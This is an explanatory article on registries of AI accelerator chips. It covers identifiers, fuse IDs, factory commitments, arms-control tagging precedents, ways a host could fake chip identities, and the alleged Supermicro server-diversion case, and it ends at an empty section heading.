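# Cloned, swapped and counterfeit chip identities in a registry of AI accelerators

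## What a registry entry has to guarantee

A registry of AI accelerators lists each advanced AI chip with its identifier, holder and location. Researchers and legislators have proposed several versions since 2023, some to enforce export controls and some to verify a future treaty on AI development. All of them depend on someone being able to trace an entry to a particular chip and be confident that the entry describes that chip.

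An AI accelerator is a processor built for the bulk arithmetic of AI systems. The best-known kind is the data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit). AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes training runs that use hundreds or thousands of accelerators together for weeks or months, and distinguishes these chips from gaming cards by the speed of the links between them. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, a registry that was complete a year ago and has had no additions since would cover less than a third of today's capacity.

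The export case for a registry starts with smuggling. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 of them into the country in 2024 and 2025. Any such estimate is uncertain because only detected schemes are visible. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and it can be diverted at each sale. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces smuggling routes through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the responsible US agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

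Under a treaty, the inspector (whoever checks the chips against the registry) has to learn how many chips the host has and then what those chips have been doing. The host is the state or company that holds the chips, and it may want to cheat. If two states agree not to train models above a certain size, finding a hall full of chips doesn't by itself show whether they have kept the agreement, because permitted and forbidden runs use the same hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would track the chips rather than search for secret data centres, because covert sites may be hard to find, many sites can work together on one training run, and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch.

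### Shavit's chip-owner directory

Shavit worked out what a chip registry would require as part of a scheme for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs. Firmware on each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights in the chip's memory, and the data centre would keep records of every run so that an inspector could match the fingerprints to declared training. These checks would achieve little if the host could train on chips the inspector didn't know about, so the scheme also needs a registry.

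Tracking begins at the factory. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at the 14-nanometre node or below, the class that efficient training needs. An international consortium of governments could count their output, for instance by continuous video of key machines, and could learn of new plants by watching sales of lithography equipment. Finished wafers then travel to other firms for cutting and packaging. That business is less concentrated, so Shavit asks for secure and verifiable transport at each step, with the most recent holder responsible for any wafers or dies that go missing. When a chip reaches its final owner, the consortium records the chip's unique ID against the owner's name in a directory that every party trusts. Engineers call this first recording enrolment. The directory also records later resales and damage, and the consortium investigates if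 one owner reports a large number of chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition. Shavit would leave out chips that individuals buy, as long as these remain few.

Inspections keep the registry accurate. The inspector picks chips from it at random and either visits the facility or, if the host does not want foreign inspectors in its data centre, has the chips sent to a neutral site.

1. The inspector checks that the chip's serial number matches the one requested. Manufacturers often burn this number into the chip, where an inspector can read it both digitally and physically. For Shavit a match confirms that this is the chip drawn in the sample, and that the host has not quietly resold it.
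2. The inspector reads the chip's logs and takes from them the fingerprints of model weights, for comparison with the host's records of its training runs.
3. The inspector looks for physical tampering with the logging mechanism, including the part that makes the chip accept only approved firmware.

Shavit argues for inspecting chips in person, rather than relying on logs sent over a network, because a host with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its ability to make truthful signed statements about itself. Most ways of doing so damage the chip, and the damage would be very hard to hide from someone who later examines it. Tamper-evident packaging would make it even harder to hide. The inspector also needs to catch only one chip from each forbidden run.

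This design depends on the serial-number check more than its brief description suggests. A match shows that the host still has the right chip only if the number cannot appear anywhere else. Otherwise, it shows only that the host can produce an object bearing that number. The tampering check targets the logging mechanism and might not catch a problem with the chip's identity. Shavit recognized this dependence and lists a burned-in ID that nobody can alter among the things chip designers must get right, along with protection against attacks that steal a chip's keys and let someone fake its logs. Chips already in use are a further difficulty because manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments may not be able to find them all.

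### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Shavit's logs rely on some standard cryptography, and so does any method by which a chip identifies itself at a distance.

A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a public formula computes from data of any length. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same hash. In Shavit's scheme, the chip stores only the hash of its model weights, so the host can keep the weights secret but can't substitute different ones later.

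A digital signature shows who produced a message. The signer holds a pair of numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer combines the message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. If an inspector asks the chip to sign a fresh random number, a recording of an old answer will fail the check.

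A certificate is a statement, signed by a trusted party, that a public key belongs to a named owner. For an accelerator, the natural signer is the manufacturer, which certifies that a given public key belongs to the chip with a given number. An inspector who has the manufacturer's public key can then recognise a chip without having seen it before.

A valid signature proves that something holding the private key made it. To establish that only one device holds that key, and that it is the device in the rack in front of them, an inspector also needs evidence about the hardware and its custody.

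### What later proposals add

The later proposals mostly fill in the administrative side. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would gather AI chips into declared facilities and keep a register of their location, type, quantity and interconnects, with serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available". Parties would give at least 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken or surplus chip would count as a working one until the treaty's own officials had certified its destruction. Without this rule, a host could report a chip as dead, have its entry removed, and keep using it. Thewording "where available" weakens the register because it allows entries that give a quantity and a type but do not identify individual chips, and such entries can be checked only by counting.

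*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out steps towards what it calls a Secure Chips Agreement. Unique IDs and a registry for state-of-the-art chips come first, followed by a documented chain of custody with random audits, and later by security features in the hardware, including location verification. This order is politically sensible because states can start a list immediately, while new hardware takes years. However, the registry would at first rely on identifiers with little hardware protection.

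Work on export controls has concentrated on location. Tavenner's piece is an interview about a 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which compared five ways of locating a chip. Only two met all its criteria: physical inspection, and ping-based verification, which estimates a chip's distance from trusted servers by timing signals between them. Ping-based verification was more cost-effective, and physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar in more than ten million simulated scenarios. But a ping locates whichever device answers, which may not be the registered chip. Scher and Thiergart identify the chip's private key as the main security issue for these checks, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere it is not. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy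 (IAPS), recommends combining timing checks with a centralised chip registry. The registry would provide an expected location to compare with the ping's estimate.

As of early December 2026, no government or treaty body is known to keep a registry of this kind. The nearest legislation is the US Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), permits about four mechanisms, one of which is periodic on-site audits or inventories. The paper objects that "periodic" falls short of random or short-notice visits. In mid-November, negotiators were still deciding whether to put the bill into the annual defence act. The semiconductor industry's trade association has called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible",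 but a sponsor of the bill says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

Nvidia has something closer to a working list. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI hardware) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the system covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and uses server telemetry and signal delay to judge whether they are where they should be. It is a vendor's compliance tool that no international inspector oversees, and it covers less than a quarter as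 many chips as were estimated to have been smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

### One entry, one chip

What all these designs take for granted is that entries and chips pair off exactly. That assumption has three parts:

1. Every chip has an entry.
2. No two chips share an entry.
3. Every entry has a working chip behind it, of the type and in the place that the entry states.

The registry should have a one-to-one correspondence between chips and entries. Suppose N chips exist and the registry has R entries. If every chip has its own entry, N is at most R, so the host has no more chips than are registered. If every entry has its own chip, N is at least R, so no registered chip is missing. The upper bound on N matters most for a treaty that caps a state's chips. The lower bound matters most for an export regulator, because a diverted chip leaves an entry with no matching chip.

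A registry can be false even when its total matches the number of objects counted at a site. Suppose a host registers 10,000 genuine chips at a declared site, then moves 2,000 of them to a secret one. If the host does nothing more, random inspection will expose the gap quickly, because one request in five lands on a missing chip and the chance that ten requests in a row all find chips present is about 11 per cent. The host therefore needs something to show for the 2,000 missing chips. If it fills the racks with 2,000 other objects, the count comes to 10,000 again, but the registry still lists 2,000 chips that are not at the site.

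| What the host does | What the inspector meets | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the labels of the missing chips to other units | The right numbers on the wrong units | The entry has no registered chip behind it, and the chip that lost its label no longer matches any entry |
| Puts in substitutes, from older cards to dummy servers | Full racks | The entry has no working chip of the stated type |
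| Presents relabelled counterfeits | Cheaper chips that pass for the listed model | The entry has no working chip of the stated type |
| Copies a registered chip's key into another device | A correct signature from the wrong device | Two devices share an entry |
| Relays the inspector's challenge to the genuine chip at the secret site | A correct signature from the right key | The entry has a working chip, but in another place |
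| Acquires chips that nobody ever enrolled | Nothing, unless someone finds them | The chip has no entry |

Copying a key can break different parts of the condition, depending on which device receives it. If the host copies the key into a cheap computer at the declared site, it hides the removal of a registered accelerator. If the host copies the key into an accelerator that was never registered, it hides the existence of an extra chip. The signature will look the same in both cases.

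### Tags in arms control

Arms-control specialists faced this problem in the late 1980s with tanks and mobile missiles. Fetter and Garwin's *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (1989) starts by noting that a complete ban on a weapon is easier to verify than a limit on its number, because a single sighting proves a violation of a ban. Under a limit, an inspector might count thirty missiles at one site in January, forty at another in June and fifty at a third in December, and still not know whether the total at any one time was above the limit. Inspecting all the sites at once would answer the question, but it would require a great many inspectors and reveal to the other side where every weapon was.

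Their solution was to make exactly as many tags as the treaty allows weapons and fix one to each. The limit then becomes a ban on untagged weapons, and nobody has to count them, because a single untagged weapon seen anywhere is evidence of a violation. In one example, a state hides 100 untagged missiles in a deployment area. Each inspection covers one per cent of the area and has a 20 per cent chance of spotting any missile there. Four inspections a year give about an 80 per cent chance of finding an untagged missile within two years, whether the treaty allows 200 missiles or 2,000.

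A registry works only if its tags are hard to fake. *Tags*, a 1990 chapter by Fetter and Garwin, shows how much this matters with the example of a state that is allowed 20,000 tanks at 50 sites and cheats by adding 2,000 more. If the tags are only painted numbers, the state can give each extra tank the same number as a permitted tank at another site. Inspectors who visit two randomly chosen sites a week and read a tenth of the tanks at each can then prove cheating only by finding both tanks of a pair. Their chance of doing so is about 1.4 per cent a week, or about even over a year. If the tags cannot be copied, about one tank in eleven has no valid tag, and an inspector who examines forty tanks on one visit to one site has a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. A registry of AI chips that relied on readable serial numbers would have the same weakness as the painted numbers.

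The 1989 chapter describes three ways to defeat a tag, and each has a counterpart in chips. The host may copy the tag, swap it from one weapon to another, or "spoof" the reader by rerouting the signal so that a valid tag somewhere else responds, which is a relay attack. Fetter and Garwin also consider which part of the weapon should carry the tag. A permanent tag on a tank's fender is nearly useless, because the owner can unbolt the fender and fit it to other tanks. A tag on the turret works, since the turret is a large part of the tank's value and hard to remove or conceal. By the same reasoning, a number on a server's casing has the same weakness as a tag on a fender.

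*Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and colleagues, 1994), a contractor's report for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, calls for an identifier that is unique, resists counterfeiting, resists transfer to another item, and shows tampering. The agency developed verification technology for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which was to cut some weapons to agreed levels instead of eliminating them, so an inspector had to be able to tell whether a particular weapon was one of those allowed. A serial number alone provides only uniqueness, and only as long as nobody puts the same number on another item. Fetter and Garwin accept a tag that the host can remove, provided the removal leaves an obvious trace.

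None of the four properties ensures that every weapon has a tag. A perfect tag stops two chips from sharing an entry and stops an impostor from filling one, but it doesn't help ensure that every chip has an entry, which requires someone to watch the factories.

### What a false identity is worth to a cheat

Shavit models the host as a "covert" adversary, which breaks the rules only if it can still appear to follow them. Such a host could use a false identity in three ways.

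The most obvious reason to fake a chip's identity is to hide that the chip is gone. In the running example, the host needs 2,000 credible answers at the declared site, or the sampling will show that chips are missing.

A false identity can also protect a chip that someone finds. If inspectors visit a second site after a tip, or an employee reports it, an accelerator there with no entry is immediate evidence of a violation, but one that presents a valid entry for that site looks like part of the permitted stock. The 2,000 moved chips in the example would need borrowed identities, because the registry places their genuine ones at the declared site, which would expose the host. If the borrowed entry belongs to another chip, the cover lasts only until somebody compares the two chips.

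The last use of a registry entry is to control access to services. Fetter and Garwin suggested putting tag readers at the gates of repair and test facilities, so that untagged weapons could not be maintained there and a cheat would have to build a parallel system in secret. A chipmaker could similarly refuse repairs or firmware updates to chips without a valid entry. The host would then want identities that pass as valid for its hidden chips, even if it expected inspectors never to see them.

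Where no such service matters, a hidden chip that nobody checks needs no identity. Fetter and Garwin acknowledge that tags on weapons cannot reveal a secret stockpile, though they can keep it from mixing with the declared one. Nuclear inspections had the same limit. Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that a system designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections.

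In the example, the 2,000 chips can run at the secret site with no label, certificate or working key. The host needs the deception at the declared site, where an inspector will check for the chips listed in 2,000 registry entries. A host that had obtained 2,000 chips before anyone enrolled them would have no gaps to fill and no reason to attack the identity system. Finding undeclared production of that sort is a separate question from whether an entry can be trusted. A host with gaps could also simply delay or refuse the inspection, and Fetter and Garwin thought a cheat would generally prefer that to letting an inspector find the proof. Shavit would count the refusal itself as a sign of guilt.

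## Serial numbers, fuse identifiers and the unit they name

Shavit's inspector compares a chip's serial number with the one in the directory. But an accelerator in a data centre comes with several identifying numbers, which different companies write at different times. One identifies the server, another the circuit board and another the silicon. The number that a registry records affects how easily a host can fake an entry and how many chips the registry counts.

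### From the carton to the board

The outermost identifier is on the carton and in the shipping papers. The seller or freight company writes it, anyone can read it, and changing it takes only a printer. According to Naci Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, in December 2025 US authorities shut down a network that had used falsified shipping documents and shell companies to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia GPUs to China.

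Each server has its own number, assigned by its maker, which Dell calls the service tag. When a technician replaces a broken system board, Dell's software restores the old tag to the new board. If that fails, the technician types it in. Dell warns that the field accepts a tag only when it is empty and that nobody can change the tag afterwards, so a mistake means replacing the board again. These rules prevent accidental changes to an existing tag, but a blank spare board will accept any tag the technician enters. The tag also stays the same when someone removes the accelerators.

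An accelerator's "serial number" is usually the serial number of its board. The chip sits in a package, which a factory solders to a circuit board along with the parts that supply its power. Some boards are cards that slot into a server, while others are modules that screw onto a larger baseboard with several other modules. Nvidia gives each board a serial number and prints it on a barcoded sticker. An inspector can read the sticker or query the driver, the software through which the operating system controls the GPU. Nvidia (2023) also describes reading the number through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that manages the server, though some servers lack one and some controllers cannot list GPU serial numbers.

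Nvidia's *Device Queries*, a reference for programmers, lists the electronic serial number as available only on products with an InfoROM, a small memory on the board, which suggests that the driver reads the number from there. The InfoROM also keeps running totals of memory errors, so it must be rewritable. The manual for Nvidia's monitoring tool calls the serial number "immutable", which presumably means that ordinary software cannot change it. Someone with physical access to the board and the equipment to write to its memory may be able to. A match between the sticker and the stored number is therefore weak evidence of the board's identity, since someone who can replace one can often replace the other to match.

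The same manual calls the serial number globally unique, but elsewhere advises against using it to select a GPU because several GPUs on one board may share it. The number is unique to the board. Nvidia's drivers also report two identifiers for the GPU itself: a UUID, which matches no printed label, and a 64-bit "per device identifier". AMD's drivers make a similar distinction between board and GPU. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Misc AMDGPU driver information*, some server cards report a serial number from the board's replaceable-part data, while newer GPUs also have a unique ID that stays the same from machine to machine.

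The slot number, tray index and module ID in Nvidia's software describe only where a GPU sits, so a replacement GPU in the same place would get the same values. An inspector can use them to find a chip but not to identify it.

### The number on the die

The fuse identifier, or ECID, is on the silicon itself. The manufacturer, or a company that tests chips for it, writes this number during wafer testing. A wafer is the disc on which a plant makes many dies at once, and a lot is a batch of wafers that go through the plant together. The fuse identifier usually records the die's lot, its wafer and its position on that wafer. Only one die can occupy a given position on a given wafer, so such a number is unique without anyone keeping a list of numbers already used.

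One layout is public because U-Boot, an open-source program for starting up computers, includes code from Nvidia that reads it. The code is for Tegra processors, an Nvidia line for tablets and embedded devices, and the company's data-centre GPUs may use a different layout. The identifier has 64 bits:

| Field | Bits | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Chip ID | 4 | The model of processor |
| Vendor | 4 | The company |
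| Fab | 6 | The plant |
| Lot | 26 | A five-character code, with about 60 million possible values |
| Wafer | 6 | One of up to 64 wafers |
| X coordinate | 9 | One of up to 512 columns on the wafer |
| Y coordinate | 9 | One of up to 512 rows |

Other chipmakers use similar identifiers. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes a 64-bit number that contains the die's lot, wafer and coordinates. The company programs this number when it first tests the device. Microchip's *Signature Row* describes a serial number made from the same fields, which a processor can read but not write or erase.

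A 2013 revision of the standard for chip test ports, IEEE 1149.1, added a register for the fuse identifier. An inspector connects an adapter to four or five pins on the circuit board and reads the number without opening the package. C.J. Clark, who chaired the working group behind the revision, told IEEE-USA InSight that the tools cost less than $250. But manufacturers often restrict the test port on finished products, so an inspector may need their help to use it.

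Each bit of the identifier is a tiny fuse. Programming a bit breaks a metal link that no electrical signal can rejoin. Someone with electrical access could corrupt the number by blowing more fuses but, as Cankaya points out, could not freely choose a new value. To do that, they would have to open the package and rebuild the circuit with a focused ion beam, a laboratory instrument that edits chips at microscopic scale. They would then have to reseal the package well enough to pass a laboratory inspection for damage to the bonds, materials and surface. Cankaya suggests that chemical analysis could also find traces of the acids used to remove packaging, but knows of no published work that has shown this for tampering.

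Blowing more fuses can still change an identifier to a few other values. If a blown fuse counts as 1, a die from column 4 of its wafer stores its column number as 100 in binary. Blowing one more fuse changes this to 101, the number for column 5. If the chip still allowed fuse programming after leaving the factory, a host could give some chips the identifiers of their neighbours. A maker can prevent this by disabling fuse programming before shipment. It can also make such a change detectable by storing each bit next to its opposite, because blowing an extra fuse would set both bits in a pair to 1.

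#### Repeating a number without altering it

Researchers disagree on how far to trust fuse identifiers. Cankaya considers them tamper-resistant enough for inspections. Koushanfar, Fazzari and colleagues (2012), in *Can EDA Combat the Rise of Electronic Counterfeiting?*, write that forgers can defeat both printed serial numbers and burned fuses, and *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019) calls fuse identifiers "susceptible to tampering". Much of this disagreement disappears when altering an identifier is distinguished from copying it. Changing the fuses on an existing die is difficult, but any device whose output the host controls can report a number read from a genuine die. Anyone who makes new dies can also blow their fuses in any pattern.

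People often read a chip's number through software rather than directly from its fuses. U-Boot's code assembles a Tegra chip's number from fields stored in separate locations. In the published version, a missing instruction makes the code return zero for every Tegra210 chip, whatever its fuses contain. The error is a bug, but a host that controlled the driver could return a registered chip's number in the same way. Reading the test port directly bypasses the driver, but any device on the other end of the pins could send the same bits.

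*Quantifiable Assurance* (2022), a survey of hardware security, recommends fuse identifiers for detecting remarked chips, where a seller has printed a better model's name on the package of a real but cheaper chip. The seller cannot easily change the die to match the print. For detecting cloned chips, the survey recommends physically unclonable functions, circuits whose responses depend on random manufacturing variation. Clark compared the fuse identifier to the serial number on a banknote, which helps police trace stolen notes. A fuse identifier can also be copied, just as a forger can print a genuine note's number on a fake. An inspector can rule out duplicates only if the chip holds a secret that it can use without revealing, such as a device identity key.

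### What counts as one chip

So far "chip" has meant one piece of silicon in one package, but large accelerators no longer look like this. Nvidia's B200, for example, has two compute dies and eight stacks of memory in one package. Even Nvidia has counted in different ways. In March 2025 it announced a rack called the Vera Rubin NVL144 after its 144 compute dies, although these sit in 72 packages. With two dies per package, a treaty that allowed a state 10,000 "chips" would permit twice as much hardware if "chip" meant a package than if it meant a die. Nvidia's drivers can also divide a single GPU into several smaller virtual devices, each with its own identifier, so an inspector who counts what the operating system lists could count too many.

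The level of hardware that an identifier names matters when accelerators are repaired. Official repairs usually replace whole components. Lenovo's instructions for servers with Nvidia H100s show a technician undoing four screws to lift each GPU module off the baseboard, and Nvidia tells owners of its own H100 systems to return failed parts and fit only the replacements it supplies. The registry can record this as an exchange, removing one number and adding another. It is harder to handle a workshop moving a working package from one board to another, which is most likely when the owner can't send anything back to Nvidia, as with smuggled chips.

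Suppose a server holds two accelerators. Board A carries package P, board B carries package Q, and each package has two compute dies. The power circuit on board A fails, and so does package Q. A technician moves package P onto board B, which leaves one working accelerator.

| Level of the registry | Working units before | Working units after | Effect on the entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 1 | 1 | Nothing changes, although half the computing power has gone |
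| Board | 2 (A and B) | 1 (B) | B's entry now describes different silicon |
| Package | 2 (P and Q) | 1 (P) | P's entry describes the same silicon as before |
| Compute die | 4 | 2 | The surviving dies keep their entries |

The registries of boards and packages reach the same total but close different entries. The difference matters if the host later repairs board A and fits it with a package that nobody enrolled. A registry of boards would then show two known boards back in service. The count would be correct and both serial numbers genuine, but board A's entry would now cover an unregistered chip. A registry of packages would reveal the chip because its fuse identifiers would match no entry.

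A registry of boards can also raise a false alarm. If the technician had moved package P to a new spare board, an inspector would find that neither registered board worked and that a working board had no entry, even though no new accelerator had entered the building. The choice of unit also matters for scrapping. The draft treaty counts a broken chip as working until officials certify its destruction, so an official would have to see package Q destroyed, and crushing board A would not meet the requirement.

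The package is the closest equivalent on an accelerator to the tank turret that Fetter and Garwin wanted to tag. Its compute dies perform the computation that a treaty or export rule is meant to limit, and removing them undamaged is much harder than unsoldering the package from its board. A registry could give each package one entry, identify it by the fuse identifiers of all its compute dies, and list the board and server as details that may change. The entry should also state the number of compute dies, so that a treaty can limit either packages or dies.

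Some proposals identify a board or a whole system by the chips it contains. *ICtoken* (2024), a scheme for tracking chips on a blockchain, identifies a circuit board by its set of chips, and an electronic device by a combined hash of its boards. SC Magazine describes a similar idea, in which manufacturers would use chip identities to create "fingerprints" for boards and whole systems. Replacing any listed chip changes the server's identity, which makes the substitution visible. Every legitimate repair also creates a new identity, so this method is better suited to recording a server's current contents than to giving it a permanent name.

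### A public commitment to the factory's record

A registry that uses die identifiers needs a reliable list of the dies that exist. Cankaya argues that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, almost certainly has such a list and should make any changes to it detectable. TSMC has not confirmed what its archive contains, so the list's existence is an inference from industry practice. The inference is reasonable because a manufacturer that knows which wafers it made can work out most of the identifiers from lot, wafer and position, even if another company blows the fuses.

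The proposal is mainly meant to guard against insiders. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets about the company's 2-nanometre process. Investigators found more than 1,000 photographs of company screens. Cankaya worries that an employee with similar access could help smugglers by deleting the records of diverted chips. Access controls and backups may not stop a determined insider backed by a state.

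TSMC would publish a short fingerprint of the record instead of the record itself. The method is a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. With four chips, whose identifiers are c1, c2, c3 and c4, it works like this:

1. TSMC hashes each identifier separately, which gives h1, h2, h3 and h4.
2. It joins h1 to h2 and hashes the pair to get h12, then does the same with h3 and h4 to get h34.
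3. It joins h12 to h34 and hashes them once more. The result is the root, and TSMC publishes only this.

If someone later changes c3, then h3 changes, so h34 changes, and the record no longer produces the published root. TSMC can also prove that chip 3 was in the record without handing over the other identifiers. It gives the inspector c3, h4 and h12. The inspector hashes c3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, and combines that with h12 to get the root. The proof grows slowly with the size of the record, and for a batch of a million chips it needs about twenty hashes.

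Cankaya proposes that TSMC publish a new root whenever it adds a batch, without revealing the batch's size. Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that secure websites, uses the same structure and has recorded more than 2.5 billion of them since 2013. It can also prove that each new version contains everything in the previous one. TSMC would need a similar proof if it kept one growing tree, because a new root alone does not show that the old entries are still there.

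TSMC can protect the identifiers by adding a secret random number to each one before hashing it. Otherwise, the inspector in the example, who learns h4 while checking chip 3, could use it to find chip 4's identifier. Fuse identifiers follow a pattern, so someone who knows the lot has only about 17 million combinations of wafer and position to try in a layout like Tegra's, and a computer could hash them all within seconds. The same precaution would help the scheme in *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024), which tracks chips and the smaller dies inside them by their hashed IDs and assumes that nobody can recover an ID without having the device.

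#### What a matching root proves

A record that matches the root is the one TSMC committed to when it published the root. Cankaya wants TSMC to publish the root early because, once a dispute has begun, either side could claim that somebody had pressured TSMC to change its records. A root published before the dispute would rebut that claim.

The root does not show that the record was complete or honest. If TSMC left out 2,000 chips, the remaining entries would still produce a valid root. Cankaya considers this far-fetched, because someone would have needed to plan secret production before governments had much reason to want it, and to keep it from outsiders and whistleblowers. The argument is fairly convincing for chips TSMC has already made, but less so for future production under a treaty, when a state would have an obvious motive to hide chips. A TSMC record would also leave out chips from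 other manufacturers, including those SMIC makes for Huawei in China.

Inspectors can partly test whether the record is complete. A wafer has a fixed number of positions, so the record should account for every die on it, including those that failed testing. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) points out that factory test files show how each die was sorted and keep a history of every edit, so they could reveal dies that an employee had taken out of the plant. This check would find a gap on a wafer, but finding a whole wafer missing from the record would require independent counts of the kind Shavit wanted from cameras in the plant. A genuine chip without an entry would also prove the record incomplete, but the record could still be incomplete even if every chip inspected had an entry.

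The commitment also does not record where a chip is now. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* estimates that as many as ten parties may have access to a chip on its way to the buyer. Cankaya cites a 2019 scheme by Zhang and Guin in which each company signs the chip's identifier when it hands the chip on. An inspector could use the signatures to find out who last accepted responsibility for a missing chip, but they would not stop the final holder from moving it.

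### AMD's provenance service

AMD already offers customers part of such a record. A customer types in an identifier or scans it from the product's barcode, and AMD's Device Provenance Service returns a hardware bill of materials, a signed document that describes the device and its origins. The document can include the plant, lot, wafer and the die's position on the wafer. A second function checks a document that someone else presents against AMD's signatures and records. The service covers AMD's own silicon first, with larger subsystems to follow.

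The signature shows that AMD issued the document and that nobody has altered it since. AMD could still change its own records and sign a new version, which a public root would prevent, although a regulator might trust AMD not to do this. The bigger limitation for a registry is that the service looks up whatever identifier it receives, so someone who copied the barcode from a genuine product onto another device would get a validly signed document describing the original product. An inspector could catch this by reading the device's fuse identifier and comparing it with the wafer position in AMD's document, as long as that identifier really came from the die.

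## Moved labels and substituted units

A host can break the link between a registry entry and a chip without touching the electronics. It can move a sticker, put another object in the rack, or control which days a genuine chip is in the building. In a 2026 criminal case, US prosecutors describe the first two methods being used with thousands of servers.

### The Supermicro-linked case

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server maker, with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Supermicro is not a defendant and says the alleged conduct broke its rules. Sun has since pleaded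 guilty, but the details below remain the prosecutors' allegations.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a scheme to send servers to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1. Liaw and Chang allegedly directed Company-1's executives to order servers as if for their own use. Supermicro delivered the servers through Taiwan, and Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The department states how much was diverted only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went to China, but press reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled.

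The number of servers is less clear. The department's statement quotes an FBI official as saying that "hundreds" were diverted, but the same quotation in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, has "significant quantities" instead. If a server cost $400,000, $510 million would buy almost 1,300 of them, so "hundreds" is probably too low.

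Company-1 grew into one of Supermicro's 15 largest buyers, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, says Supermicro's compliance staff responded by holding shipments and starting audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. One auditor never inspected the servers, according to Scannell, in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*. Sun supplied photographs and videos while the auditor enjoyed entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

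The servers in those pictures were replicas, and prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of these non-working copies in places where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. Some stood in a rented warehouse for a Supermicro audit in August 2025. The group allegedly reused some of them in December, when the US Commerce Department came to check that the exported servers were still with their stated buyer. Before that visit, Sun and a broker unpacked the replicas, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them and their boxes, and repacked them. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. Sun then made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection, according to the indictment as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

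The Justice Department has not explained what started the investigation or whether the Commerce officer believed the display. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer whom Gerut interviewed, said Supermicro's compliance staff had apparently not detected the scheme. The indictment came about three months after the December inspection, so investigators may already have suspected Company-1 when the officer arrived, but this is a guess.

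Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four conspiracy counts, covering export controls, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice. A judge will sentence him in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) relays a report that prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in August, reportedly including an Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, over forged documents for illegal server exports.

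### What each check would have shown

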